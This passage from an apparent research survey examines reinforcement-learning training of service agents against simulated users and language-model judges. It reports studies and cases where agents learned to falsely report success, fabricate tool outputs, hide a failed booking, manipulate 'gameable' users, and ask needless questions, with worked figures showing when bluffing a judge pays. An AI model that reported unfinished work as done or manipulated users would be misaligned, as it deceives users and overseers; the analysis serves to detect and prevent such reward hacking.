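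Some prompts and scripts make what the simulated user reveals depend on how the agent sounds. *InfoPO* (2026), a method for training agents to gather information from users, has a prompt that tells the simulated user to offer more relevant information if the agent seems to be making good progress. An agent could learn to sound as if it is making progress even when it isn't. In a sample task from *LOGIGEN*, a business traveller doesn't mention needing a hotel until the agent summarises the bookings so far and offers further help. Asking "Can I help with anything else?" is good service here, and the script is right to reward it, but it becomes a problem if the agent asks this instead of specific questions.

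There is less evidence that agents learn to make users end the conversation early. *InfoPO* tells its simulated user not to stop just because the agent seems helpful, which shows that its developers considered the risk but not that any agent exploited it. An end-state check usually removes the incentive, since an unfinished refund scores 0, but it doesn't when the right outcome is no refund. If the kettle arrived 40 days ago and the agent says only "Sorry, I can't help with that", a compliant customer replies "Okay, thanks anyway" and leaves. The agent scores 1 without explaining the refusal, because the data are correctly unchanged. Suh and colleagues cite work in which language models learned targeted manipulation and deception, but those models were optimised for the simulated user's own feedback.

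### The temperature experiment

*LOGIGEN* measures overfitting to one simulated user. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on tasks with database checks, using DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer. The training was run once with the customer's temperature set to 0.1 and once with it set to 1.0. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. If two continuations have probabilities of 60% and 40% at 1.0, lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises their ratio to the tenth power, giving 98% and 2%. A phrasing that draws out a hint slightly more often than not at 1.0 could therefore work almost every time at 0.1.

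The agent trained with the low-temperature customer earned more reward, and earned it sooner, than the other agent. The developers then tested both on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, with two models playing the user. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the first agent's scores stayed high throughout. With GPT-4.1, its retail score peaked around steps 600 to 700 and then fell sharply, while the other agent's scores held steady or improved and eventually overtook the first agent's.

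The same agent stayed strong when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer but deteriorated when GPT-4.1 did, so it had become dependent on something about DeepSeek-V3.2 rather than forgotten how to do the tasks. A more difficult customer would not be enough to explain the decline with GPT-4.1, because that would have lowered the score from the start.

*LOGIGEN* infers from curves, not conversations, that the agent had found phrasings this customer favoured. The agent may instead have got used to the order in which DeepSeek-V3.2 reveals facts, and acted too soon when GPT-4.1 revealed them in another order. The higher training reward is also weak evidence that the agent exploited the customer's preferences, because at a temperature of 1.0 a simulated customer will sometimes misstate what she wants, and the agent then fails because of the customer's error. Since GPT-4.1 is also a language model, the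 experiment doesn't show how either agent would do with people.

### Testing for dependence on the simulated user

*LOGIGEN*'s comparison is a cross-simulator test, which evaluates an agent with a simulated user it did not train with. A single score is hard to interpret because some simulated users are easier than others. A better measure is how much the gap between the agent's scores with the two users grows during training. If an agent scores 50% with its training user and 45% with another before training, and 80% and 60% after, the gap has grown by 15 points.

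Testing whether agents specialise to their training user requires several checkpoints. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an exploratory study in which one agent trained with gpt-oss-20b as its user and another with the larger gpt-oss-120b. After four epochs, each agent did better than the other with its own training user, by 3.9 and 8.8 points respectively, which suggested that they had specialised. After eight epochs, the ordering had reversed.

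Cross-simulator tests also miss faults that the simulated users share. If both models answer "Anything else?" with the rest of their prompt, an agent that relies on the question will pass with either. Deng and colleagues' two prompts suggest a more revealing test, which keeps the same user model but has the simulated customer refuse to answer generic questions.

Developers can also measure the leakage directly, by listing the facts in the customer's prompt and counting how many she discloses before the agent asks for them. The difficulty lies in deciding what counts as asking. *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark for legal consultations in Chinese, had two legal experts write test questions for each case and agree in advance which facts each one entitles the agent to hear. Adapted to the refund desk, the tests would look like this:

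| Test | What the agent says | What the customer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "What date did the kettle arrive?" | Give the date |
| Indirect | "Do you remember when the parcel came?" | Give the date |
| Broad | "Our refunds have a time limit." | Not give the date |
| Fact withheld | The direct question, with the date removed from the prompt | Say that she doesn't know |

A customer who fails the broad test discloses too much, and one who fails the last test invents an answer. Such tests should use the same conversations for every simulated user. *RLVER* (2025), which trains agents to respond with empathy, does this to compare an ordinary simulated user with one that must not reveal its hidden objectives. The conversations should include some from the trained agent, because a count based on the untrained agent's polite, specific questions could miss the one question that gets the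 customer to disclose everything.

Telling the model to withhold a fact may not be enough. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied language models playing survey respondents who were supposed to know little or nothing about a product. The models' own knowledge affected their ratings of well-regarded products even when the prompt explicitly said the respondent was ignorant. Surveys differ from customer service, but the result is a reason to remove a fact from the prompt instead of asking the model to ignore it.

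Several designs withhold details of the user's goal until they are needed. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) rewrites the user's sub-goals in generic terms that don't give away the details. *LOGIGEN* strips internal identifiers from its customer scripts and lists what the customer does not know. The benchmark in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) releases a hidden fact only when a question matches it, and otherwise returns a stock reply such as "I haven't decided yet". If an agent's success drops sharply when its developers introduce a rule like this, the agent was probably relying on leaked facts.

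Agents can also exploit the rules that limit what a simulated user reveals. The benchmark in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* releases every hidden fact that a question matches, so an agent trained against it might learn to open with a long list of questions. *InfoQuest* (2025) limits its simulated user to one piece of information per message but offers subtle guidance after two unproductive turns, which could teach an agent to waste two turns to get that guidance.

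There is some evidence that an agent can learn to ask useful questions from a simulated user that knows the whole goal but reveals it selectively. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to ask about an image that a user wants. The simulated user had the full description but was told to answer only what the agent asked, and some versions ran out of patience. The agent's reward was the share of the missing details that it recovered. In 456 sessions with 76 people, the trained agent helped them match a reference image more closely than the untrained one did, with fewer questions and in less time. But describing a picture is a more cooperative task than disputing a refund, and the study doesn't test whether the agent could handle a user who agrees to the wrong thing.

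### The case for starting with cooperative users

A weak agent needs some successes to learn from. If it succeeds in 2% of its attempts with a difficult customer, 85% of groups of eight attempts will contain no successes, and the agent learns nothing from those groups under GRPO. If a cooperative customer raises the success rate to 20%, only 17% of groups will contain no successes.

Leaked information may also help such an agent very little. When Deng and colleagues had the simulated customer state her entire goal in her first message, the agent's success rate rose only from 15.4% to 18%, so most of its failures evidently had some other cause.

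Bao and colleagues tested the argument by training agents with clear and unclear simulated customers. They made a customer unclear by randomly replacing sentences in its replies with "[inaudible]", each with a probability of up to 0.4. The customer wasn't told which sentences the agent had missed. The table gives success rates for Qwen3.5-4B on τ²-bench's retail tasks and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks. Where sentences were replaced, the probability was 0.4.

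| Customer in training | τ²-bench, clear | τ²-bench, masked | ToolWOZ, clear | ToolWOZ, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Clear | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| Masked | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Agents trained with the clear customer also improved with the masked one, and training with the masked customer was no better. Mixing the two or gradually increasing the masking made no difference beyond noise. Three runs of one configuration differed by up to 6.1 points, so the 5.6-point improvement with masked customers on ToolWOZ is uncertain. But the smaller Qwen3.5-2B gained 23 points in the same comparison (from 40.7% to 63.7%).

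GRPO gives every turn in an attempt the same credit. Bao and colleagues' method adds a comparison between turns from different attempts that reached the same situation. When trained with masked customers, the 2B model succeeded with 76.8% of them on ToolWOZ using this method, compared with 72.0% using GRPO.

These results support starting with customers who express themselves clearly. They provide little evidence about customers who agree to everything, because the masked customer is as patient and compliant as the clear one and differs only in how much of what she says reaches the agent. *LOGIGEN*'s low-temperature agent also suggests that the benefit can run out. Its retail score with GPT-4.1 peaked only after at least 600 training steps, so the predictable customer seems to have been useful until then. The training reward did not signal the decline that followed.

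## Can a simulated user judge whether the task succeeded?

In the refund desk example, a program compares the payments table with the expected result and gives the reward. Many tasks have no such program, because some requests, such as "help me write a complaint", have no single correct outcome, and building a database behind every tool takes a lot of work. Developers therefore often let a language model decide whether the agent succeeded, and the obvious candidate is the model that already plays the user.

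A simulated customer has little basis for judging whether the task succeeded. When the agent writes "I've refunded $60 to your card", the customer sees that message but not whether the agent called the payments service, whether the call returned an error, or what the ledger now contains. A real customer finds out days later if the money doesn't arrive, but a simulated one gives its verdict before then.

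### What each kind of judge can see

| Who decides | Knows the right outcome? | Sees the tool calls? | Sees the ledger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user model scores its own conversation | Only the customer's wishes | No | No |
| The user model ends the episode, which counts as success | Only the customer's wishes | No | No |
| A separate model that knows the hidden goal scores the transcript | Yes | Only if the transcript includes them | No |
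| A program checks the facts and a model rates the manner | The program does | The program doesn't need them | The program does |

*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the user model score its own conversation in one of its eight environments. The agent argues against a claim that the simulated user strongly agrees with. A single call to the user model returns both its reply and its new position on a seven-level scale, and the agent earns a sixth of a point for each step towards "strongly disagree". This is reasonable for persuasion, where the user's stated opinion is the outcome, but a simulated customer asking for a refund can only guess whether it was issued.

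Counting the end of the conversation as success is even cruder, because customers also leave when they give up. The user simulator in *CollabLLM*, a training method described below, outputs the same stop marker whether it has what it wanted or judges that the assistant can't help.

A simulated user can end a conversation satisfied even when the task has failed. In a retail example from *GAUGE* (2026), a study of language models as judges of such conversations, a customer wants all his pending T-shirt orders changed to purple. The agent gets 12 of 13 tool calls right and reports that both changes are complete, although one order never changed. The customer ends the conversation satisfied. A panel of people rated the conversation 5.5 out of 7, so a more realistic simulated customer would probably have missed the error too.

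A separate judge can be given information that the simulated user lacks. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses one 8-billion-parameter model to play the user, the tools and the judge. The user can end the episode, but the judge assigns the reward of −1, 0 or 1. Its prompt contains the user's intent and the tools that the agent should have called. Such a judge can detect, for example, that the agent refunded a toaster instead of a kettle. But if it reads only the messages, it can't distinguish a false report of the correct refund from a true one.

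### When bluffing pays

Suppose the agent truly completes 60% of its tasks and the judge passes all of those. Of the failures, the judge passes 5% when the agent admits them and 30% when the agent presents them as successes. The average rewards are

honest reporting: 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.62

bluffing: 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.72

Bluffing raises the expected reward by the failure rate times the difference between the pass rates for bluffed and admitted failures, here 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the gain is only 0.025, so the incentive to bluff is strongest on hard tasks and early in training. Bluffing also weakens the incentive to do the work, because a real success has an expected reward 0.95 higher than an admitted failure but only 0.70 higher than a bluffed one.

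GRPO acts on this difference within a single task. Suppose the payments service returns an error in all eight attempts at the kettle refund. The agent admits this four times and falsely claims success four times, and the judge accepts one of the false claims. That attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, so the false claims average +0.38 and the admissions −0.38. An end-state check would give all eight attempts zero, which would encourage neither the false claims nor the admissions.

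Reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviour that the agent sometimes shows, and current agents already make false reports. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined AppWorld, a set of personal-app tasks with database checks. Among agent designs that explicitly signal completion, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success. It also found that language-model judges treat a confident closing message as evidence of completion, the weakness that the calculation assumes.

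*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour under pressure, includes cases from recent models. Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota in a Gmail clean-up task and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. GLM 5.3 FlashX, working on an Amazon return, made up tool outputs and return numbers after login and API errors. Neither study shows that training against a credulous judge caused these reports.

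### Agents that learned to hide a failed booking

The most direct experiment on that question is by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to behave safely, and trained it on simulated thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback, usually from a copy of the same model. The training method, KTO, learns from individual replies marked good or bad. They repeated the training over several rounds, each time collecting new conversations with the latest version of the agent.

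In one of their four settings, the user wants to book a ticket and the agent's booking tool returns an error. The user can't see the tool call and tends to give negative feedback if the agent mentions the error. The agent learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book.

In another setting, which resembled therapy, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some were "gameable", meaning they gave good feedback when the agent encouraged them. Even when only 2% were gameable, the agent learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. The agent could tell the groups apart because their background descriptions differed, and the result held even when the descriptions did not call gameable users gullible. A developer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing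 no gameable user, so such selective harm is easy to miss. With a hidden tool error, by contrast, every customer is gameable because none can see the ledger.

Two remedies had limited success. The first mixed standard safety data into every round of training. Even when this made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, although it improved the agent's scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks. The second used GPT-4o-mini to veto harmful conversations before the agent trained on them. Williams and colleagues tried prompting it with a plain instruction, a list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off, and they also tried using the vetoed conversations as negative examples. The vetoes often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, the vetoes stopped the agent from lying about the booking, but it learned to discourage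 users from travelling instead, which is harder to detect.

Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble, and wrote the prompts that made users punish bad news. The results show that a model will learn to exploit such a flaw in a judge during training, but they don't measure how many real customers have it. The conversations lasted only one or two turns and involved no real users, though the researchers cite concurrent work in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who evaluated their answers. They saw the same pattern in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but nobody seems to have published a direct replication on models from 2025 or 2026.

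### Crediting turns and conversations

An environment can reward the agent during the conversation instead of only at the end. *UserRL* studies how to use such rewards. Its travel environment gives a reward of 0.2 for a question about one of the user's preferences, 0.2 for a successful search, 0.8 for an acceptable booking and 1.0 for the best one.

Another of its environments rewards clarifying questions and uses separate model calls to play the user and judge the agent's questions. The user model answers without knowing which details the developers want the agent to uncover. A second call receives the list of missing details and decides which of them the question addresses. A question earns 1.0 for an important detail and 0.4 for a minor one, minus 0.2 for each additional detail it covers. A vague question such as "Is there anything else?" earns little, even if the user reveals a lot in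 reply, because the reward depends on the question and not the answer.

GRPO needs one score per conversation, so Qian and colleagues compare two ways of combining the rewards r₁, r₂, … from successive turns:

sum = r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

discounted = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ = 0.8

If the only reward is 1 for a completed refund, the sum of rewards is 1 no matter when the refund happens. The discounted score is 0.64 for a refund in the third turn and 0.21 for one in the eighth, which gives the agent a reason to ask fewer questions.

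They also vary how much credit each turn receives. Passing on the raw rewards made training collapse, because most turns earn nothing even when a question in one of them led to the answer. The alternatives were equal credit for all turns, credit for later rewards, and a formula that raises a reward of zero to 0.5. Equal credit with the discounted score worked best, averaging 0.565 across the eight environments for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.508 with the plain sum. For Qwen3-4B the figures were 0.527 and 0.466, and the untrained model scored 0.293. On the τ-bench tasks, which keep their database check, the 8B model instead did slightly better with the sum (21.2% against 18.2%, a difference of five tasks).

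The researchers then replaced the simulated user with people in two guessing games. In one, the agent has to guess what the user is thinking of. With people instead of GPT-4o as the user, the 8B model's success rate rose from 56% to 78%, and the 4B model's rose from 61% to 78%. In the other, the agent has to uncover the twist in a story, and the 4B model's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

GPT-4o answered with little more than "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people treated the game as cooperative and volunteered hints. The improvement shows that the agents could use better hints, but not that training helped, since the reported comparison includes no untrained agent playing with people. Both games have a hidden answer to check the guess against, so they don't test whether people would believe a false report of success.

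### Combining a factual check with a judgment of manner

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward each reply for where it leads. A simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, continues the conversation from that reply. The reward is an average over three such continuations of up to two further turns, with each continuation scored as

task score − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + judge's score for manner

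The task score compares the result with a reference. For code, it depends on whether the program passes its tests, and for documents, on how much the text overlaps with a target text. The second term penalises length. With the λ of 0.0001 used for documents, the penalty for 2,000 tokens is 0.2. A language model supplies the last term, which covers qualities such as how well the assistant engages with the user.

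One example shows why it matters to score a reply by what happens in later turns. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model writes code that also removes common words, which the user did not request. The trained model asks which behaviour the user wants. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers the code. The tests give both replies zero, because the code is wrong and the question contains no code. Two turns later, the question has led to a program that passes the tests, so the forward-looking reward is higher for the question than for the code.

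In simulation, training improved how the model interacted much more than the results it produced. On document writing, the trained Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.8 for overlap with the target text, while the original model, prompted to ask questions, scored 35.0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the trained model 92 out of 100 for interactivity and the prompted one 62.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk write a document with one of three assistants. Compared with the original model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. The share of participants who rated their document as very good rose from 39.3% to 56.9%. This is good evidence that training with a simulated user and a partly subjective reward can help real people. But these participants could read the document they were rating, so the result may not apply to tasks such as refunds, where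 the customer can't inspect the ledger.

The trained model also asked more needless questions. In a separate question-answering test, it asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% before training, but also on 27.7% of clear ones, up from 9.6%. One participant in the human study complained that the model asked for information they had already given.

Adding a manner score to a factual check can lead GRPO to reinforce false reports. Suppose all eight refund attempts fail, and the judge scores manner at 0.9 for the four that cheerfully report success and 0.5 for the four that honestly report failure. Even if manner counts for only a tenth of the reward, the false reports get an advantage of +1 and the honest ones −1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Multiplying the two scores avoids this, because a failed refund then earns zero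 whatever its manner score.

### The case for user judgments

A database check doesn't cover whether the agent asked for consent, explained a refusal clearly or wasted the customer's time. The people affected are the natural judges of these things. *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds that realistic goals, such as asking a useful clarifying question or keeping a helpful tone, often have no result that code can verify.

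Judged rewards can also improve an agent's performance on tests that don't use the training judge. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a language-model judge and emulated tools. It scored 8 points higher on τ²-bench and 12 points higher on ToolSandbox, another tool-use benchmark, than the same model with supervised training alone. Tang and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B generally did better after training in an environment it simulated itself than with rival methods that needed annotated data or proprietary models. They gave a negative reward to any attempt that called no tools, so the model couldn't earn a reward by claiming success without using any.

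Both methods use a separate judge with more information than the customer has, instead of relying on the customer's verdict. This is the most promising way to keep the benefits of judgment without rewarding false reports.

### Making the judge harder to fool

The judge should see what the tools returned. In one case from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent wrote that it had attached the staff handbook to a welcome email, but its tool call contained no attachment. A judge with access to the call noticed the discrepancy. A judge with tool logs can still miss such errors, since it may put too much weight on a confident closing message.

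*CM2* gives the judge a checklist of yes-or-no questions, each with conditions for passing and a label indicating which part of the transcript to examine. For the refund desk, one question might be "Did the payments service confirm a refund of $60 to the original card?", with a label pointing to the tool's response, not the agent's message. Zhang and colleagues prefer yes-or-no questions because GRPO's normalisation can magnify random differences between open-ended scores. They also found that spreading rewards across more steps could amplify noise and destabilise training, so they recommend using detailed criteria but rewarding the agent at only a few points.

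A developer can use two of these judgments to separate lying from failing. *MCAIR* (2026), a study of how to detect false reports, checks whether the record supports the conclusion that the task was completed and whether the final message claims it was. Only an unsupported claim of completion is unfaithful, so an honest report of failure is faithful. In the earlier example, suppose the judge still misses 30% of bluffs but the agent loses a point for each one it catches. A bluff then scores 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 on average, less than the 0.05 for an admission. Any penalty above 0.36 would make a bluff score less on average than an admission. The −1 in Tang and colleagues' scheme doesn't reliably do this, because an attempt that meets hardly any of the criteria also gets −1, whether or not the agent admits it.

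Testing with a different judge can reveal tricks that work only on the training judge. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models to write the next human message in a conversation, with the small Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as judge. The models learned to write overly long messages, repeat earlier ones and offer several alternative replies in brackets. Filters and a length-based reward stopped some of this but led to new tricks. All the tricks were less effective on Claude Opus 4.5, which was not used in training. However, a second judge will not catch false claims of success if both judges accept confident reports as true.

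Developers can calibrate a judge against human ratings, but the raters need to know what happened. A judge calibrated to the panel that gave the failed T-shirt order 5.5 out of 7 would learn to repeat the panel's mistake. Developers can run a more useful check by taking failures confirmed by the ledger, presenting some honestly and others as successes, and comparing how often the judge passes each kind. With 100 of each and the pass rates assumed earlier, the estimated difference would be 25 percentage points with a standard error of about 5, which is enough to detect the problem.

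*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) also tests its simulator of user engagement on held-out data before using it to supply rewards. Developers need to repeat such a test with reports from later checkpoints, because training favours the false reports that the judge is most likely to accept.

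## Do trained, difficult or adversarial user simulators help?

Removing facts from a simulated customer's prompt prevents the simulator from leaking them, but the customer's writing style, patience and objections still come from an assistant model. Developers can also train a model specifically to play the customer.

### Training on human conversations

An assistant model learns to predict the reply to a person's message. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained UserLM to predict the person's next message from the conversation so far. They also found that when assistants were prompted to act as users, the better assistants were worse at simulating them. When UserLM played the user in coding and maths conversations, GPT-4o's score as the assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

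Naous and colleagues attribute the fall to greater realism, but a simulated user that leaves out part of the task would also cause a fall. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* tested UserLM-8B on chatbot tasks and found that it conveyed only 64% of the details of its goal, compared with 96% in real conversations. GPT-4o may therefore have failed some tasks because UserLM-8B didn't give it all the details.

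The same paper trains a successor, UserLM-2.0, first on human messages and then by reinforcement learning with the reward

quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the simulated user copies its instructions, repeats itself or starts answering like an assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the goal's details that the simulated user conveys. Termination adds 0.2 if the user ends the conversation after conveying every detail and subtracts 0.2 if the user ends it too early. Naturalness is 1 if a small classifier classifies the messages as written by a real person.

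With a fixed classifier, the simulator reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. The researchers therefore retrained the classifier every 25 steps, partly on the simulator's latest conversations. They tested each version with three separate detectors and counted a conversation as natural if at least one detector classified it as human.

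| Naturalness reward in training | Conversations that passed |
|---|---|
| None | 42.0% |
| Fixed classifier | 11.3% |
| Language-model judge, scores from 1 to 5 | 14.0% |
| Language-model judge, comparison with a real conversation | 24.5% |
| Classifier retrained during training | 71.8% |

Three of the four naturalness rewards made the simulator less natural than using no such reward. Even the 71.8% figure overstates naturalness, because fooling one detector is enough. The strictest detector, trained to recognise one particular simulator, gave UserLM-2.0's conversations an average 9.4% probability of being human, down from 25.3% before reinforcement learning. Real conversations averaged 96.4%. Reinforcement learning improved coverage from 76% to 88%, but it made the simulator easier for this detector to recognise.

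Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, had more success with a language-model judge. Their judge sees a person's earlier messages and two replies in the same context, one real and one simulated. It gives a score s from 1 (the real reply is clearly the person's) to 7 (the simulated one is), and the reward is

(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

The cap removes any incentive for the simulator to seem more human than the real person, which in early runs was a sign that it was exploiting the judge. Wang and colleagues then recruited 360 people to make the same choice. These participants picked the simulated reply over the real one in 57% of chat comparisons, up from 49% without reinforcement learning. For Reddit discussions, they picked it 50% of the time, about as often as when the simulator was trained with a simpler reward for resembling the real reply.

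These participants judged single replies, but whole conversations are harder to fake. *MIMESIS* reports that a language-model judge distinguished its simulator's conversations from real ones 88.7% of the time, the lowest rate of any simulator in the comparison.

### Adding private thoughts and difficult habits

The *MIMESIS* simulator is first trained with UserLM's method on 21.2 million examples from 62 collections of conversations. The paper calls this stage mid-training because it comes between a model's general training and the more specialised stages. But chat logs don't record why people wrote what they did, and training on them alone suppressed the model's reasoning. On one simulation test, its accuracy fell from 60.7% to 25.7%, and the median length of its reasoning fell from 540 words to 56.

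The next stage uses ThoughtTrace, a set of 2,155 conversations in which participants reported why they sent their messages and what they thought of the replies. The simulator learns to write a similar private thought before each message. With this stage, accuracy on the same test was 63.0%.

Reinforcement learning follows, on 23 simulation tasks and a customer-service task built around 13 difficult behaviours found in ThoughtTrace. The most common was judging an answer by a standard the user never stated. Others include adding requirements late, only partly answering a clarifying question, and insisting on something after the agent has explained that it is impossible. Two-thirds of the customer-service episodes prescribe one of these behaviours and the rest are neutral. The reward is

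(2.0 × behaviour shown + 1.5 × timing + 1.0 × naturalness + 0.5 × consistency with the task) / 5

The simulator receives half the reward if it announces the behaviour instead of showing it, as in "as a frustrated customer, I will now…". The 9-billion-parameter model did this in 41% of its first attempts but had mostly stopped within 50 steps.

Consistency with the task makes up only a tenth of the reward, so a simulator that displays the behaviour perfectly but contradicts the facts of its own order can still score 0.9. This may help explain why, in the retail task with a customer who dislikes sharing information, the 9B simulator, unlike the human participant, kept refusing to identify itself and finally asked for a transfer. No agent that followed the service rules could have completed the task. The 4B simulator hesitated and then cooperated.

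Such cases can't be the norm, because the 9B simulator's calibration error on τ-bench was 0.069, compared with 0.188 for GPT-5.5. It also stayed cooperative in neutral episodes, so training did not make it difficult all the time.

### How agents trained with MIMESIS performed

The researchers froze the 9B simulator and used it to train Qwen3-8B for 100 steps in five of the *UserRL* environments. They trained a second agent the same way with GPT-5.5 as the user. They then tested both agents in all eight environments with nine simulators that neither agent had trained with: five frontier models and four released user simulators. The table gives averages over the nine simulators and also shows the τ-bench tasks separately.

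| Agent | All eight environments | τ-bench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.5 | 2.4% |
| Trained with GPT-5.5 | 26.10 | 14.1% |
| Trained with MIMESIS | 29.54 | 15.6% |
| Trained with MIMESIS and coaching | 31.09 | 14.3% |

The agent trained with MIMESIS had a higher overall score than the one trained with GPT-5.5 under each of the nine test users, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. This is good evidence that it had not merely adapted to one simulator. But the overall score combines environments with different scales, and much of the difference comes from the FunctionGym environment, where the average rose from 6.3% to 20.5%. Scores on the τ-bench tasks, which most resemble the refund desk, rose by only 1.4 points, or about two tasks out of 165. Adding coaching removed most of that gain. All nine test users were language models, so the experiment does not show whether training with MIMESIS better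 prepares an agent for people.

Coaching makes use of the simulator's private thoughts. Suppose the refund agent asks for a postcode and the simulated customer thinks, "I already gave my email, why isn't that enough?" A separate model reads the thought and her next message, and writes a note such as "Try the email address first." A copy of the agent then receives the note and recalculates the probability of each token in the original reply. Each token gets the weight

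σ(5 × change in log-probability)

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. A token whose log-probability rises by 0.5 gets a weight of 0.92, and one whose log-probability falls by 0.5 gets 0.08. Training then reinforces the tokens in proportion to their weights, in addition to the usual GRPO update. The agent never sees thoughts or notes when it is working with a user. Since the thoughts are the simulator's inventions, coaching is only as good as the simulator's account of what annoys people.

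### Prescribing difficult behaviour

Developers can make a simulator difficult by instructing it rather than training it. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) defines four kinds of behaviour: asking for services that don't exist, digressing, showing impatience, and sending incomplete messages. The simulator still gives the agent everything it needs, so a failure can fairly count against the agent. State-of-the-art agents did significantly worse with these users on τ-bench and on MultiWOZ, an older set of booking dialogues, and some agents hallucinated more.

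However, telling a simulator to be difficult can produce a caricature. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examined the character directions in τ-bench's customer scripts. Given the line "You are extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions such as "*sobbing*", while GPT-4o just wrote that it was really upset. With such directions, GPT-5-mini's average message grew from 514 to 1,218 characters, and its rate of frustration words rose from 2.1% to 16.7%. The difficulty of a script therefore depends on which model plays the customer.

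Removing the directions raised the agent's average success rate on retail tasks from 61.4% to 68.4%. The rate rose with all six user models, and with GPT-4o as the user it rose from 60.5% to 77.2%. Success on airline tasks hardly changed.

Zhu and colleagues replace the directions with profiles drawn from real chatbot users. Each profile pairs up to 15 commands with examples from that person's messages, such as a command to use "hmm" when hesitating and a quotation that shows how often the person did so. The examples matter because commands alone can make the simulated user exaggerate. In 600 conversations, a judge compared simulated users with real ones on five behavioural dimensions. On average, they matched 45.3% of the time with a profile and 24.2% without. Technical knowledge raised the average without profiles because it already matched 93% of the time. The other four dimensions rose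 from 6–8% without profiles to 26–39% with them.

The profiles made τ-bench slightly harder, lowering average success by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail, though changes for individual user models ranged from +7.3 to −15.5 points. Zhu and colleagues regard the extra failures as weaknesses of the agent that cooperative users had hidden, but in some of their examples the customer seems to be at fault. In one airline task, a terse customer asked the agent to cancel "the reservations as listed" without saying which two she meant, and the agent cancelled four. In another, the script required the customer to insist on a refund five times and then leave without cancelling, but a hesitant one agreed to cancel at the first suggestion. If these were training episodes, the agent would lose reward for the customer's departure from the script.

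*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) automates the search for suitable personas. A short program turns traits such as terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity on or off, and writes style instructions for each of up to ten versions of a customer, all with the same goal. A language model repeatedly edits the program, and an archive keeps the programs that score best on two measures.

The first is human-likeness, the probability that a classifier assigns to a conversation being human on the basis of 19 features such as message length and frequency of pushback. The second is coverage:

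coverage = 1 − (H + P) / (2 × average distance between two human conversations)

Here H is the average distance from a human conversation to the nearest simulated one, and P is the average distance from a simulated conversation to the nearest human one. Negative values count as 0. If all ten personas are the same moderately polite customer, H is large because many real people have no counterpart. P grows if one persona talks nonsense, so including P keeps the search from drifting towards strange behaviour that fools the classifier.

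Human annotators mistook the resulting simulated users for people 80.4% of the time, nearly twice as often as they did the default simulator. Agents fine-tuned on these users' conversations also did better with live users. The human data for the customer-service tasks come from Zhou and colleagues' 495 conversations with paid participants, so the search can only capture as much variety as those participants showed.

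### A simulator that adapts to the agent

All these simulators stay the same while the agent learns. An adversarial simulator would instead keep looking for customers that the current agent serves badly. The objective is

max over π of min over u in U of J(π, u)

where J(π, u) is the expected reward of an agent with policy π when u is the user, and U is the set of users that the simulator can play. In training, the simulator changes to lower the reward, the agent changes to raise it, and the two alternate.

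If U is unrestricted, the simulator soon learns to play a customer who never identifies her order. Agents that follow the service rules always score 0 with her, so they learn nothing from these attempts. Adding tasks where the right outcome is no refund doesn't help. If they make up a fifth of the tasks, the highest possible worst-case score is 0.2, and an agent that refuses everyone gets the same score as an excellent one.

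Three invented customers show how different constraints prevent this.

| Customer | Agent's success now | Best possible success | Distance from human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| States everything at once | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.3 |
| Answers only specific questions | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| Never identifies her order | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

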